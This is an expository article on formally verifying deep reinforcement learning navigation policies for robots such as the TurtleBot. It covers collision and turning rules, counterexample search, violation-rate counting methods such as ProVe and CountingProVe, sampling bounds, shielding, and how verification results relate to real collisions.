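The team solved this with a *sliding window*. The beams are 30° apart and each turn is also 30°, so after a turn most beams point where a neighbouring beam pointed before. Suppose the seven readings, from left to right, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 m. After a right turn, the first six readings must be 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 m, and only the seventh is new.

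The query for alternating turns contains two copies of the network, with equations that link their readings in this way. The distance to the goal stays the same and the angle to it changes by 30°. The first copy must output a right turn and the second a left turn. All lidar readings must be at least 0.2 m, so the robot isn't boxed in and doesn't need to keep turning.

To check a full circle of 30° turns on the spot, the verifier needs twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. The copies take in 84 lidar readings, but most are duplicates because the robot senses only twelve directions as it turns. This makes the search smaller, though it is still much slower than checking a single step.

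In one of the team's simulated examples, the robot alternates between right and left forever. When the researchers add an obstacle 30° to its left, the readings change, and the robot breaks out of the loop and reaches the goal. A test route might easily miss a failure that depends on the position of a single obstacle.

The sliding window works only when the robot turns in place among stationary obstacles. When the robot drives forward, all seven distances change in ways that depend on the shape of the room, so the verifier needs a model of the robot's motion and surroundings to check a whole journey.

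### The results for 780 policies

Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms. DDQN trains the network to estimate the future reward of each action. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. PPO also adjusts the policy directly, but uses a second network to estimate future rewards and limits how much each update can change the policy.

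Checking six rules for each policy took 4,680 queries. The single-step collision queries usually finished within seconds, the queries for alternating turns within minutes, and the full-circle queries within a few hours.

| Result | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that broke a collision rule, out of 260 | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Policies that could alternate forever, out of 260 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
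| Full-circle queries that found a violation, out of those that finished | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

Adding the three turning rules raised the number of failing policies from 752 to 778, and the two that passed were both trained with PPO. The policies' success rates, all at least 96%, did not reflect these differences.

PPO did best at avoiding collisions and full circles, but its policies were more likely than Reinforce's to get stuck alternating, so the ranking of the algorithms depends on which rule is checked. Of Reinforce's 125 full-circle violations, 120 were to the right, while the other two algorithms showed no strong preference for either direction.

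A policy can obey a rule at one stage of training and break it at a later one. The team compared the saved stages of each training run and found 21 cases of this for full-circle rules with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. So even if an earlier version of a policy has been proven to obey a rule, the final version still needs to be checked.

The verifier reached the 12-hour limit without an answer in 9.6% of all queries. All of these timeouts were in full-circle queries, about 29% of which timed out. The percentages in the table exclude the unfinished queries and could shift noticeably if violations are unusually common or rare among them.

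Passing the collision rules also doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid collisions. The researchers counted a violation only if the score for moving forward beat the alternatives by a set margin. The three algorithms produce scores on very different scales, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers set each margin to be larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in ordinary driving. The margin was 0.042 for DDQN and 4.821 for PPO. But the robot takes the action with the highest score, however small its lead. A policy that passed could therefore still drive into an obstacle, and the true number of policies that can collide may be higher than 752.

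Reinforce and PPO produce policies that choose actions partly at random. The team checked them as if they always took the highest-scoring action, so a violation means the policy may collide but doesn't measure how likely a collision is.

Finally, the researchers ran policies on a physical TurtleBot and confirmed that those the verifier had flagged did collide or turn endlessly. They describe these checks only in general terms, with a video, and give no counts, so we know that some counterexamples correspond to real failures, but not how many.

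### Is a quicker search good enough?

A gradient attack searches for counterexamples but does not prove that none exist. It starts from one input, calculates how a small change to each reading would affect the scores, shifts the input slightly in the direction that favours the forbidden action, and repeats. This takes far less computation than verification and works on very large networks.

Amir and colleagues ran such an attack, the Basic Iterative Method, on all 780 policies and all three collision rules. Each attack started at the centre of the allowed ranges, took 40 steps of size 0.01, and used the same score margins as the verifier.

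| Collision violations found | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 405 | 671 | 345 | 1,421 |
| Verifier | 765 | 761 | 600 | 2,126 |

The attack missed a third of the violations. The verifier found almost the same number for DDQN and Reinforce, but the attack found far fewer for DDQN. A team using the attack's results to choose a training algorithm would have wrongly concluded that DDQN was much safer.

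The comparison somewhat understates what gradient attacks can find, because this one started from only one point for each query. Restarting it from many points would probably have found more violations, but a failed attack still wouldn't prove that none exist. Several current verifiers combine the two methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, first runs a gradient attack and tries to prove the rule only if the attack finds no violation.

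### The bravery score

Policies that avoided collisions still differed in how close they would go to an obstacle. The TurtleBot team measured this with a *bravery score*, calculated from the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy would still drive forward.

The verifier can find this distance by binary search, which halves the range of possible answers with each query. In each query, it checks whether the policy can ever choose to drive forward when an obstacle ahead is closer than a chosen distance and there is enough space elsewhere. If so, the verifier tries a shorter distance next; otherwise, it tries a longer one.

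The team searched between 0.18 and 1 m, starting at the midpoint, 0.59 m. The braver of the two surviving policies can drive forward with an obstacle closer than that, so the next distance to try is 0.385 m. It never drives forward with an obstacle that close, so the threshold must be between 0.385 and 0.59 m. After seven queries, the remaining range is less than a centimetre wide. The search gave 0.42 m for this policy and 0.88 m, about twice that, for the other survivor. The bravery score is one divided by the distance, or about 2.4 and 1.1. Almost all of the searches took only minutes.

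This distance covers every reading in the allowed set, so unlike the clearance on a test route, it doesn't depend on which routes the testers chose. But it reflects only the policy's riskiest decision, so a policy that drives forward at 0.42 m for one unusual combination of readings gets the same score as one that does so routinely.

The score also measures caution more than safety. The team preferred the less cautious policy, if it had passed the collision rules, because shorter paths use less energy.

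### Does one counterexample matter?

The main objection to these verdicts is that a single input is enough to fail a policy, even if the robot will never encounter it. The forward-collision rule lets six lidar readings vary independently between 0.2 and 1 m. For the TurtleBot, such readings are at least physically possible, because someone could place a pole at the right distance in each of the seven directions. With the 1,200 lidar rays that some newer policies use, most independent combinations would not resemble any real room.

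A yes/no verdict doesn't reflect how likely a situation is, and a possible situation can be very rare. If a policy always turns the robot away half a metre from a wall, the robot may never be 18 cm from one, so what the policy does at that distance may hardly matter.

A pass/fail verdict also leaves too few policies to choose from. At a pass rate of 2 in 780, a team that trained 50 policies would probably have none that passed, and the verdict wouldn't show which of the failures was best. Counting the rules each policy broke would help a little, but many policies would tie, because each of the three collision rules was broken by at least 196 of PPO's 260 policies.

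One response is to choose a more realistic set of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the common practice of starting from one situation and allowing only small changes to its readings, such as sensor noise. If the starting situation is realistic, any counterexample is close to something the robot could meet. But a proof then covers only those small changes, so it doesn't rule out a collision with a thin pole in another situation.

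Later researchers have also replaced the yes/no verdict with a measure of how much of the input set a policy gets wrong, which lets them rank policies that fail. For example, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces an "adversarial rate" that builds on the earlier violation rate.

A team can make a policy that fails verification safer to use by adding a shield, which can replace the policy's unsafe actions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to estimate which of them are safe. A verifier then checks the regions that look safe, and any region with a counterexample joins the unsafe group. When the robot is running, the shield needs to operate only in the potentially unsafe regions.

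These methods address much of the objection about ranking, but not the one about rare inputs. The robot may almost never enter a large region of failures but may enter a tiny one at every doorway.

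## What share of dangerous inputs does a policy handle wrongly?

The violation rate is the share of a safety property's input set on which the policy chooses the forbidden action. The safe rate is the rest:

violation rate = volume of the violating inputs / volume of the whole input set

safe rate = 1 − violation rate

If the inputs take only rounded values, such as whole centimetres, the volumes become counts of points.

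Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, introduced both rates to choose among trained policies with similar rewards or success rates. When a task has several rules, they average the rates.

The two-beam policy from the last section is simple enough to work out by hand. In its unsafe version, the scores are:

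forward = ReLU(f + s − 0.6)

turn = ReLU(s − 0.5) + 0.05

The rule forbids driving forward when the front distance f is between 0.1 and 0.2 m and the side distance s is between 0.2 and 1 m. These ranges form a rectangle, and researchers call such a set a box however many inputs it has. Three smaller rectangles cover it:

| Front distance f | Side distance s | Share of the box | What the policy does |
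|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.15 m | 0.2 to 1 m | 50% | Always turns |
| 0.15 to 0.2 m | 0.5 to 1 m | 31.25% | Always drives forward |
| 0.15 to 0.2 m | 0.2 to 0.5 m | 18.75% | Drives forward if f + s is above 0.65 |

In the last rectangle, the violating inputs form a triangle that covers about 1.6% of the whole box. The violation rate is therefore about 32.8%.

### Interval propagation and splitting

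For a larger network, a program has to find such rectangles automatically. It can use interval propagation to check a whole box of inputs at once. The program replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Multiplying a range by a negative weight swaps its ends, and a ReLU replaces any negative end with zero.

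Over the whole two-beam box, the ranges of the two scores overlap, as in the last section, so the program can't determine which action the policy chooses. It splits the box in two and recomputes the ranges for each half, repeating this until the ranges no longer overlap.

Suppose the program reaches a small box where f is between 0.175 and 0.2 and s is between 0.6 and 0.62. The forward score is then between 0.175 and 0.22 and the turn score between 0.15 and 0.17, so every input in this box violates the rule. If f is instead between 0.1 and 0.125, the forward score is at most 0.145, and every input in the box is safe. The program adds up the volumes of the violating boxes to get the rate.

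The calculated ranges are usually too wide, because the program bounds each score separately even though both depend on the same readings. Keeping each score's formula, instead of just the end points of its range, avoids much of this error. When s is above 0.5, forward − turn simplifies to f − 0.15, so the side distance no longer matters and one cut at f = 0.15 is enough.

In larger networks, the calculated output range can be far too wide. Corsi and colleagues ran ten million inputs from one box through a network and found outputs spanning 0.0091. For the same box, Neurify, a formal verifier, calculated a range 11 wide. Neurify needed much smaller boxes to get useful ranges, and the number of boxes grows quickly with each round of splitting.

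### Why the 2020 method proves nothing

Corsi and colleagues saved time by estimating the ranges from samples. For each box, their program draws random inputs, runs the network on them and takes the lowest and highest values of each score as its range. It then compares the ranges and cuts the box if they overlap, as before.

With 20 samples, the program estimated a range of 0.0063 for the box above, much closer to 0.0091 than Neurify's 11. But sampling can make a box look safer than it is, because sampled scores always lie inside the true range, so the estimated range can be too narrow but never too wide. If 1% of a box violates the rule, 20 random inputs all miss that part 82% of the time, and the program may then count the whole box as safe.

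The team acknowledged that such an underestimate isn't acceptable in formal verification, and called the method semi-formal. On three rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, its estimates came within 1% of Neurify's safe rates and took a fraction of the four to six minutes that Neurify needed.

In 2021, the same three researchers published ProVe, which computes the violation rate formally and checks many boxes at once on a graphics processor. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) used ProVe to evaluate robot policies.

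### Counting every violation

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) formulates the violation rate as a formal counting problem. Other researchers had already studied counting for binarised networks, which are restricted to two-valued numbers, but converting an ordinary network into a binarised one generally changes which inputs violate the rule.

The exact method works with any verifier that always reaches an answer. For each box, it runs one query for an input that violates the rule and another for an input that obeys it. If no input violates the rule, the box adds nothing to the count. If no input obeys it, the whole box counts as violating. If both kinds of input exist, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the queries on each half.

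The paper's example is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output must never be negative. The input pair (1, 0) gives −5, so a yes/no verifier could stop there and report a violation. With each input rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. The exact method finds that 8,951 of them violate the rule, a violation rate of 87.7%.

Counting can take longer than searching for a single counterexample because it has to classify every box, while a search can stop once it finds a counterexample. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact method took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

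A theoretical reason for this is that counting violations is #P-complete, as Marzari and colleagues proved. In an NP problem, the task is to decide whether a solution exists. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, and #P-complete problems are among the hardest in that class. The proof uses Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT puzzles into networks. With inputs limited to 0 and 1, each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Counting 3-SAT solutions was already known to be #P-complete.

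*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) describes ProVe_SLR, a program that combines ProVe's parallel checks with a method that keeps linear formulas for each unit's lower and upper bounds. ProVe_SLR found exact rates for three networks of the TurtleBot's size in 3 to 4.5 hours each. The plain method reached the 24-hour time limit on all three.

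### Scaling up from one small piece

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also proposed CountingProVe, which counts exactly in one small piece of the box and scales the result up. It works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs and keep those that violate the rule.
2. Choose one input, such as the front distance, and cut the box at the median value among the violating inputs. About half of the violations then lie on each side.
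3. Choose a side at random, with equal probability, and discard the other.
4. Repeat with the next input until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.

After s cuts, the program calculates:

estimate = 2^(s − β) × violation rate in the piece × share of the original box that the piece fills

The small number β lowers the estimate slightly, for a reason explained below, and this example leaves it out. Suppose the true violation rate is 40% and a single cut puts a third of the box on the left and two thirds on the right. If each side has half the violations, then each side's violations take up 20% of the original box. The violation rate is therefore 60% on the left and 30% on the right, and both give the correct estimate: 2 × 60% × 1/3 = 40% and 2 × 30% × 2/3 = 40%.

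Uneven cuts make individual estimates vary more but don't change their average. If the left side contains 30% and the right side 10%, the estimate is either 60% or 20%, which still averages 40%. This holds for any number of cuts, s, because each violating input has a 1 in 2^s chance of remaining in the final piece, and multiplying by 2^s compensates for that.

With β = 0.02, the factor 2^(−β) makes the average estimate 98.6% of the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. An estimate above the true rate is more than 2^β times its own average, so the probability that the estimate is too high is at most 2^(−β), or 98.6%.

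That guarantees almost nothing for one run. But CountingProVe performs t independent runs and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if every run was too high:

probability that the lowest estimate is too high ≤ 2^(−βt)

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or 1 in 128. The lowest estimate is therefore a lower bound on the violation rate with 99.2% confidence, however badly the cuts divided the violations.

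For an upper bound, the program applies the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracts the result from one. Marzari and colleagues assign 99.2% confidence to the whole interval, which is slightly too high. Each end has its own 1 in 128 chance of being wrong, so the argument guarantees only 98.4% confidence that both are right.

A larger β needs fewer runs but gives a much wider interval. On a network with a true violation rate of 55.2%, five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19.4% to 84.4%. With the standard settings, the program took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.1% to 57.5%.

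| Network | Exact violation rate | Time for exact count | CountingProVe interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, no. 20 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 inputs, no. 68 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 inputs, no. 09 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| 10 inputs, no. 76 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
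| ACAS Xu 2.1 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.3 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.4 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.5 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | Not finished | Over 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The intervals can distinguish a network with a rate near 10% from one near 75%, but they can't rank the five ACAS Xu networks, because any rate between 2.35% and 3.43% lies within all five intervals. The paper's appendix extends the test to 34 ACAS Xu networks, and a rate of 2.4% lies within every interval, including the one for network 3.3, which a standard verifier proved to have no violations.

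At these settings, more computing time would not narrow an interval below about 1.4 percentage points, because the factor 2^(−β) alone makes it that wide even if every cut is perfect. Many of the ACAS Xu networks differ by less than that.

### Why not just draw random inputs?

There is a much simpler way to estimate a violation rate: draw random inputs from the box, run the policy on each and record the share that violates the rule. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of inputs needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

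number of inputs = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of one percentage point with 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01) requires about 26,500 inputs, whether the policy has two lidar beams or 1,200. For ACAS Xu, CountingProVe is set to use three million random inputs just to choose where to cut.

Results from the same research group show how well sampling works. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, estimated safe rates for many ACAS Xu networks from a million random inputs each. Three of these networks also have exact rates from ProVe_SLR, for the same rule:

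| ACAS Xu network | Exact violation rate | Time | Rate from a million random inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.44% | 0.5 s |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.15% | 0.5 s |
| 5.8 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min | 2.26% | 0.5 s |

The teams used different computers, but that explains little of the difference in time. The results on random inputs also show how the five networks whose intervals overlapped rank. Their estimated violation rates are 0.75% for network 2.1, 0.91% for 2.4, 1.78% for 2.3, 1.81% for 2.5 and 2.65% for 2.7. The typical sampling error is below 0.02 percentage points, so only 2.3 and 2.5 are too close to rank.

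This is consistent with the proof that counting is hard, because the proof concerns exact counts and sampling allows a small error. If an estimate may be off by a hundredth of a percentage point, we can't use it to tell a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion, which is the original NP-complete problem.

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli respond to the argument for sampling with an experiment on a network with three inputs. A million random samples revealed no violations, but ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012%. They conclude that sampling may not be sufficient where robots could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

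The experiment is weaker than it looks because, at that rate, a million random inputs contain only 1.2 violations on average, and about 30% of such samples contain none. A careful analyst who found none in a million would report, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.00046%, not that it is zero. The true rate was below that bound. Ten million inputs would almost certainly have included a violation.

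Sampling can never prove that the rate is zero, but an ordinary verifier can, without counting the inputs that cause violations. It is therefore usually better to use random inputs to rank policies that violate a rule, and a verifier to check any policy that shows no violations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) estimates violations from samples during training because formal tools are too slow to run at every step.

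### Finding where the violations are

The method that splits boxes records where the violating inputs lie, as well as how common they are. Engineers can't tell from the rate alone which situations to fix, but with the locations they can add those situations to the training data or apply a shield to them. The locations are a stronger argument for formal counting than the rate is, though newer methods can map the regions with much less computation.

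One of them is ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced in their work on safe regions. Like the 2020 method, it samples each box and splits those with mixed results, but it uses enough samples to support a statistical guarantee. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and lists the box as safe only if all of them obey the rule. If more than 0.5% of the box violated the rule, the chance that all 3,500 inputs would obey it would be below 0.995^3500, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, there is at least 99.9% confidence that no listed box violates the rule in more than 0.5% of its area. By the same reasoning, 20 safe samples give 99% confidence only that at least 79% of a box is safe.

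For ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe listed 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They covered 97.5% of the input set, while sampling gave a safe rate of 99.25%, so ε-ProVe measures the rate less accurately than plain sampling. ProVe was also used to check all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe for a smaller network. Two of them contained violations, in less than 0.05% of their volume.

Thousands of boxes are hard for an engineer to interpret. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, a method designed to produce fewer. RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate the inputs that produce the chosen output from the rest. Each tree divides the inputs by simple thresholds, such as "front distance below 0.2 m", so each branch ends in a box. RF-ProVe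 keeps the boxes that appear to contain only inputs with the chosen output and tests them with new samples.

They compared it with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, whose regions contain no errors, on an aerospace control task with a target of covering 90% of the relevant inputs:

| Method | Regions | Coverage | Share of wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
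| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The second round of samples matters. Without it, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes, and 3.4% of the inputs in them were wrong.

In 2026, researchers began using such maps during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a second kind of network, a safety certificate, and guides further training with the regions where the certificate fails. Each check returns whole regions, so training needs fewer rounds of verification.

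Other recent methods keep the certainty of formal verification but calculate bounds on the violation rate instead of its exact value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a program that calculates a lower and an upper bound, which tighten as it cuts more boxes. For the two-beam policy, the three rectangles already put the violation rate between 31.25% and 50%, and cutting the mixed rectangle would narrow that range. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness checks, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier formal tool.

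*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to decide where to divide the input space and a verifier to check each piece. The samples affect only the method's speed, so the bounds remain certain. Both methods can also give likely inputs more weight than unlikely ones, which the ordinary violation rate doesn't do.

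### Why the rate is not a probability of collision

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* describes the violation rate as the probability of violating the rule. That is correct only if every input in the box is equally likely, which is not the case for a robot as it drives. Corsi and colleagues had already cautioned in 2020 that the rates do not measure the true probability of a violation during normal use.

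The difference can be extreme. In the TurtleBot's rule for an obstacle straight ahead, the other six lidar beams can each read anything from 0.2 to 1 m. In an open room with a single pole ahead, all six might read at least 0.9 m. That range covers one eighth of each beam's allowed values, so such readings make up (1/8)^6, or about 4 millionths, of the box. A policy could drive into every such pole and still have a violation rate of about 0.0004%. Another policy could have a high rate because it mishandles combinations of readings that no real room produces.

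The rate also depends on the bounds the analyst chooses for the box. The two-beam policy violates its rule on 32.8% of inputs when the front distance ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 m. The rate is zero for the range from 0.1 to 0.15 m and 65.6% for the range from 0.15 to 0.2 m.

Changing the box can even reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy E wrongly drives forward whenever the side distance is above 0.9 m, and policy F does so whenever the front distance is above 0.18 m. In the original box, E has a violation rate of 12.5% and F has a rate of 20%. If the front distance ranges only up to 0.18 m, E's rate is still 12.5% but F's drops to 0%.

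Published rules differ this much. Amir and colleagues let the six other beams vary almost freely. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli tested networks of the same size with a rule in which the three middle beams detect something close ahead and the four outer beams read at least 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Both rules forbid driving forward into an obstacle, but their violation rates are not comparable because the first rule covers a wide variety of surroundings and the second little more than a single scene.

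## What do violation rates show about policies that already succeed?

A policy's safe rate can fall while its success rate stays high, even within one training run. Corsi and colleagues found this in 2020 with a simulated TurtleBot 3 that had 19 lidar beams, moved forward at a constant speed and could turn left, turn right or go straight. They wrote two rules for when an obstacle was close in front. The robot had to turn right if an obstacle was also close on the left, and turn left if one was also close on the right. They trained with five seeds and plotted the average safe rate next to the average success rate.

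The success rate and the safe rate followed similar trends as the robot learned the task. Around epoch 25,000, long after the robot had begun to succeed regularly, the safe rate dropped but the success rate didn't. The team noticed that the policies had started to take shorter paths, closer to obstacles. A reward that favours short routes would explain this. Anyone who kept the final version of such a policy would have discarded a safer one with about the same success rate.

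The safe rate was also high at the start of training, before the robot could do anything useful. Corsi and colleagues explain that the untrained robots stayed at or near their starting point, but the safe rate doesn't depend on where a robot drives. An untrained network scores well only if it happens to avoid the forbidden actions. For example, a network that ignored its sensors and always turned right would obey the rule about obstacles on the left for every input. A high safe rate therefore means little without a high success rate.

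The safe rate also dropped late in training for a simulated robot arm, but in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, it kept following the reward. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which covers thousands of trained policies, reports that the unsafe regions of the input set can move unpredictably as training continues.

### Similar success, different violation rates

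Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, compared policies that had all reached a high success rate. Their robot is a small boat for monitoring water quality, which they simulated on water with moving waves. It has 15 lidar beams and two propellers. They wrote three rules:

- With an obstacle near the left side, go straight or turn right.
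- With an obstacle near the right side, go straight or turn left.
- With obstacles near both sides, go straight.

The two training methods, PER and PEPPO, regularly test randomly altered copies of the network and move the network towards a copy that does better. Both reached a success rate of about 95%. Each method's violation rate is an average over the five most successful policies from each of its three most successful seeds.

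| Method and seed | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Obstacles on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PER, seed 1 | 9.3% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| PER, seed 2 | 5.3% | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| PER, seed 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| PEPPO, seed 1 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| PEPPO, seed 2 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| PEPPO, seed 3 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.1% |

With PER, changing only the seed moved the average violation rate over the three rules from 1.1% to 6.5%. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that violation and success are "not necessarily related". But they measured only the most successful policies, so they show only that a high success rate doesn't guarantee a low violation rate. Policies that fail often might still have higher violation rates.

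The boat's network also has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so the same lidar reading can lead to different actions depending on what the boat sensed earlier. This makes a violation rate harder to define, because the analyst has to decide which memory contents to count.

That decision can matter more than the differences between policies. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten policies with memory on each of three grids, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For a given position, they calculated the share of memory contents that would make the policy choose an action leading to a collision. Most random memory contents can never arise while the robot drives, so they recorded the contents that did arise in training and trained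 a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then drew a million random memory contents and kept only those the classifier accepted, about one in eight or nine.

| Grid | Violation rate, all random contents | Violation rate, plausible contents only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Counting all contents, including implausible ones, makes the policies on the smallest grid look the worst. Counting only plausible contents, the policies on the 8 × 8 grid have a violation rate more than nine times as high as those on the smallest grid. An exact calculation on the 4 × 4 grid gave 1.4%, so the classifier worked well there. On the largest grid, the error margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. All these policies had performed well in training, and their average reward did not reveal the 13.4% violation rate.

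### A clean test record and a failed proof

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares test runs with a verifier's results on the same policies. In its Particle World task, an agent has to reach a target on a flat area while avoiding obstacles. The researchers trained more than 250 policies with PPO, changing only the seed, and selected the best five. These had success rates between 91.3% and 97.3%, and none of them collided in 100 random trials. But for each of the five, the verifier found inputs on which the policy would hit a wall.

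The two results are compatible, because a policy with a collision rate of a few per cent can still complete a hundred trials without a collision. Elsewhere, the paper reports collision figures of 0.21% to 0.62% for the same five policies. If these are shares of runs, even the worst policy would complete 100 runs without a collision more than half the time.

The researchers also picked the five best of more than 250 policies for a robot with local sensors and no map. They used sampling to mark regions of the input set where each policy might act unsafely. Two policies spent 53% and 62% of their steps in such regions, while the other three spent between 1% and 3%. The method merges neighbouring regions, so some of the marked inputs are safe. Even so, the difference is very large for policies that were all chosen for their high success.

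A statistical check of whole runs gave similar results for other machines. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), several standard training methods produced policies for CartPole and a small four-rotor drone that earned comparable total rewards. All of these methods failed the safety check, and some of their policies failed the task completely under certain conditions.

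### Do lower rates mean fewer collisions?

A violation rate would be more useful for choosing a policy if it predicted how often the robot will crash. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023), which presents CROP, a method that writes safety rules automatically during training. When the robot collides, CROP takes the sensor readings from one step earlier and puts a small range around each of them. The new rule forbids the action that caused the collision whenever all the readings fall within those ranges. For example, if the robot drove forward with a front reading of 0.06 and hit something, the rule might forbid driving forward when the front reading is between 0.04 and 0.06 and the other beams' readings are within their own ranges. CROP then merges similar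 rules into one that covers wider ranges.

The team trained a simulated TurtleBot 3 with 21 lidar beams and six actions, using four versions of PPO with ten runs each:

- CROP subtracts a penalty based on the rules it has collected.
- The hand-written version subtracts a penalty based on five rules that people wrote in advance.
- The collision-penalty version subtracts a penalty for each collision.
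- LPPO tries to keep the number of collisions below a limit.

The policies were then tested in a room that was new to all of them. The last column below adds up the violation figures for the five hand-written rules. Those figures come from a separate formal check of the policies trained among fixed obstacles.

| Training method | Mean successes | Collision cost in the new room | Violation score in the new room | Formal violation, five rules added up |
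|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.74 |
| LPPO | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.22 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.58 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 | 79.7 | 1.89 |

In the new room, the four methods rank in the same order by violation score as by collision cost. If the two measures were unrelated, the rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

The agreement between violation score and cost is weaker evidence than it seems. CROP calculates its violation score only after a collision, so a policy that never collides scores zero, even if it would handle other situations badly. The score and the cost are therefore bound to rise together to some extent. The first three methods also differ by less than their results vary between runs, so the agreement depends mostly on one extreme case, the method with hand-written rules.

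The formal check has no such built-in link to collisions, and its results differ. The policies trained on hand-written rules had the second-lowest violation of those rules but by far the highest collision cost in the new room. Ranking methods by the formal figures alone would have put these policies ahead of two methods with about one fortieth of their collision cost.

Another comparison partly supports a link between violation rates and collisions. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* trained a larger wheeled robot in three ways and checked five rules about nearby obstacles. One method trained only in the final, difficult room. The other two started in easier rooms, and one of these froze part of the network before each move to a harder room. Training only in the difficult room gave a violation rate of 10.4%. The method with freezing reduced this to 6.9%, and its collision rate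 was about ten percentage points lower. Starting in easier rooms without freezing reduced the violation rate only to 9.4%, and the collision rate was slightly higher than with training only in the difficult room.

These studies compare averages for whole training methods. The Particle World data can be used to compare individual policies, because the researchers also ran each of the five policies with a shield that replaced unsafe actions.

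| Policy's seed | Collisions without the shield | Actions the shield replaced | Steps in possibly unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.21% | 5.6% | 32.4% |
| 239 | 0.27% | 5.3% | 44.5% |
| 12 | 0.33% | 9.6% | 28.6% |
| 251 | 0.41% | 11.0% | 37.6% |
| 258 | 0.62% | 10.9% | 33.8% |

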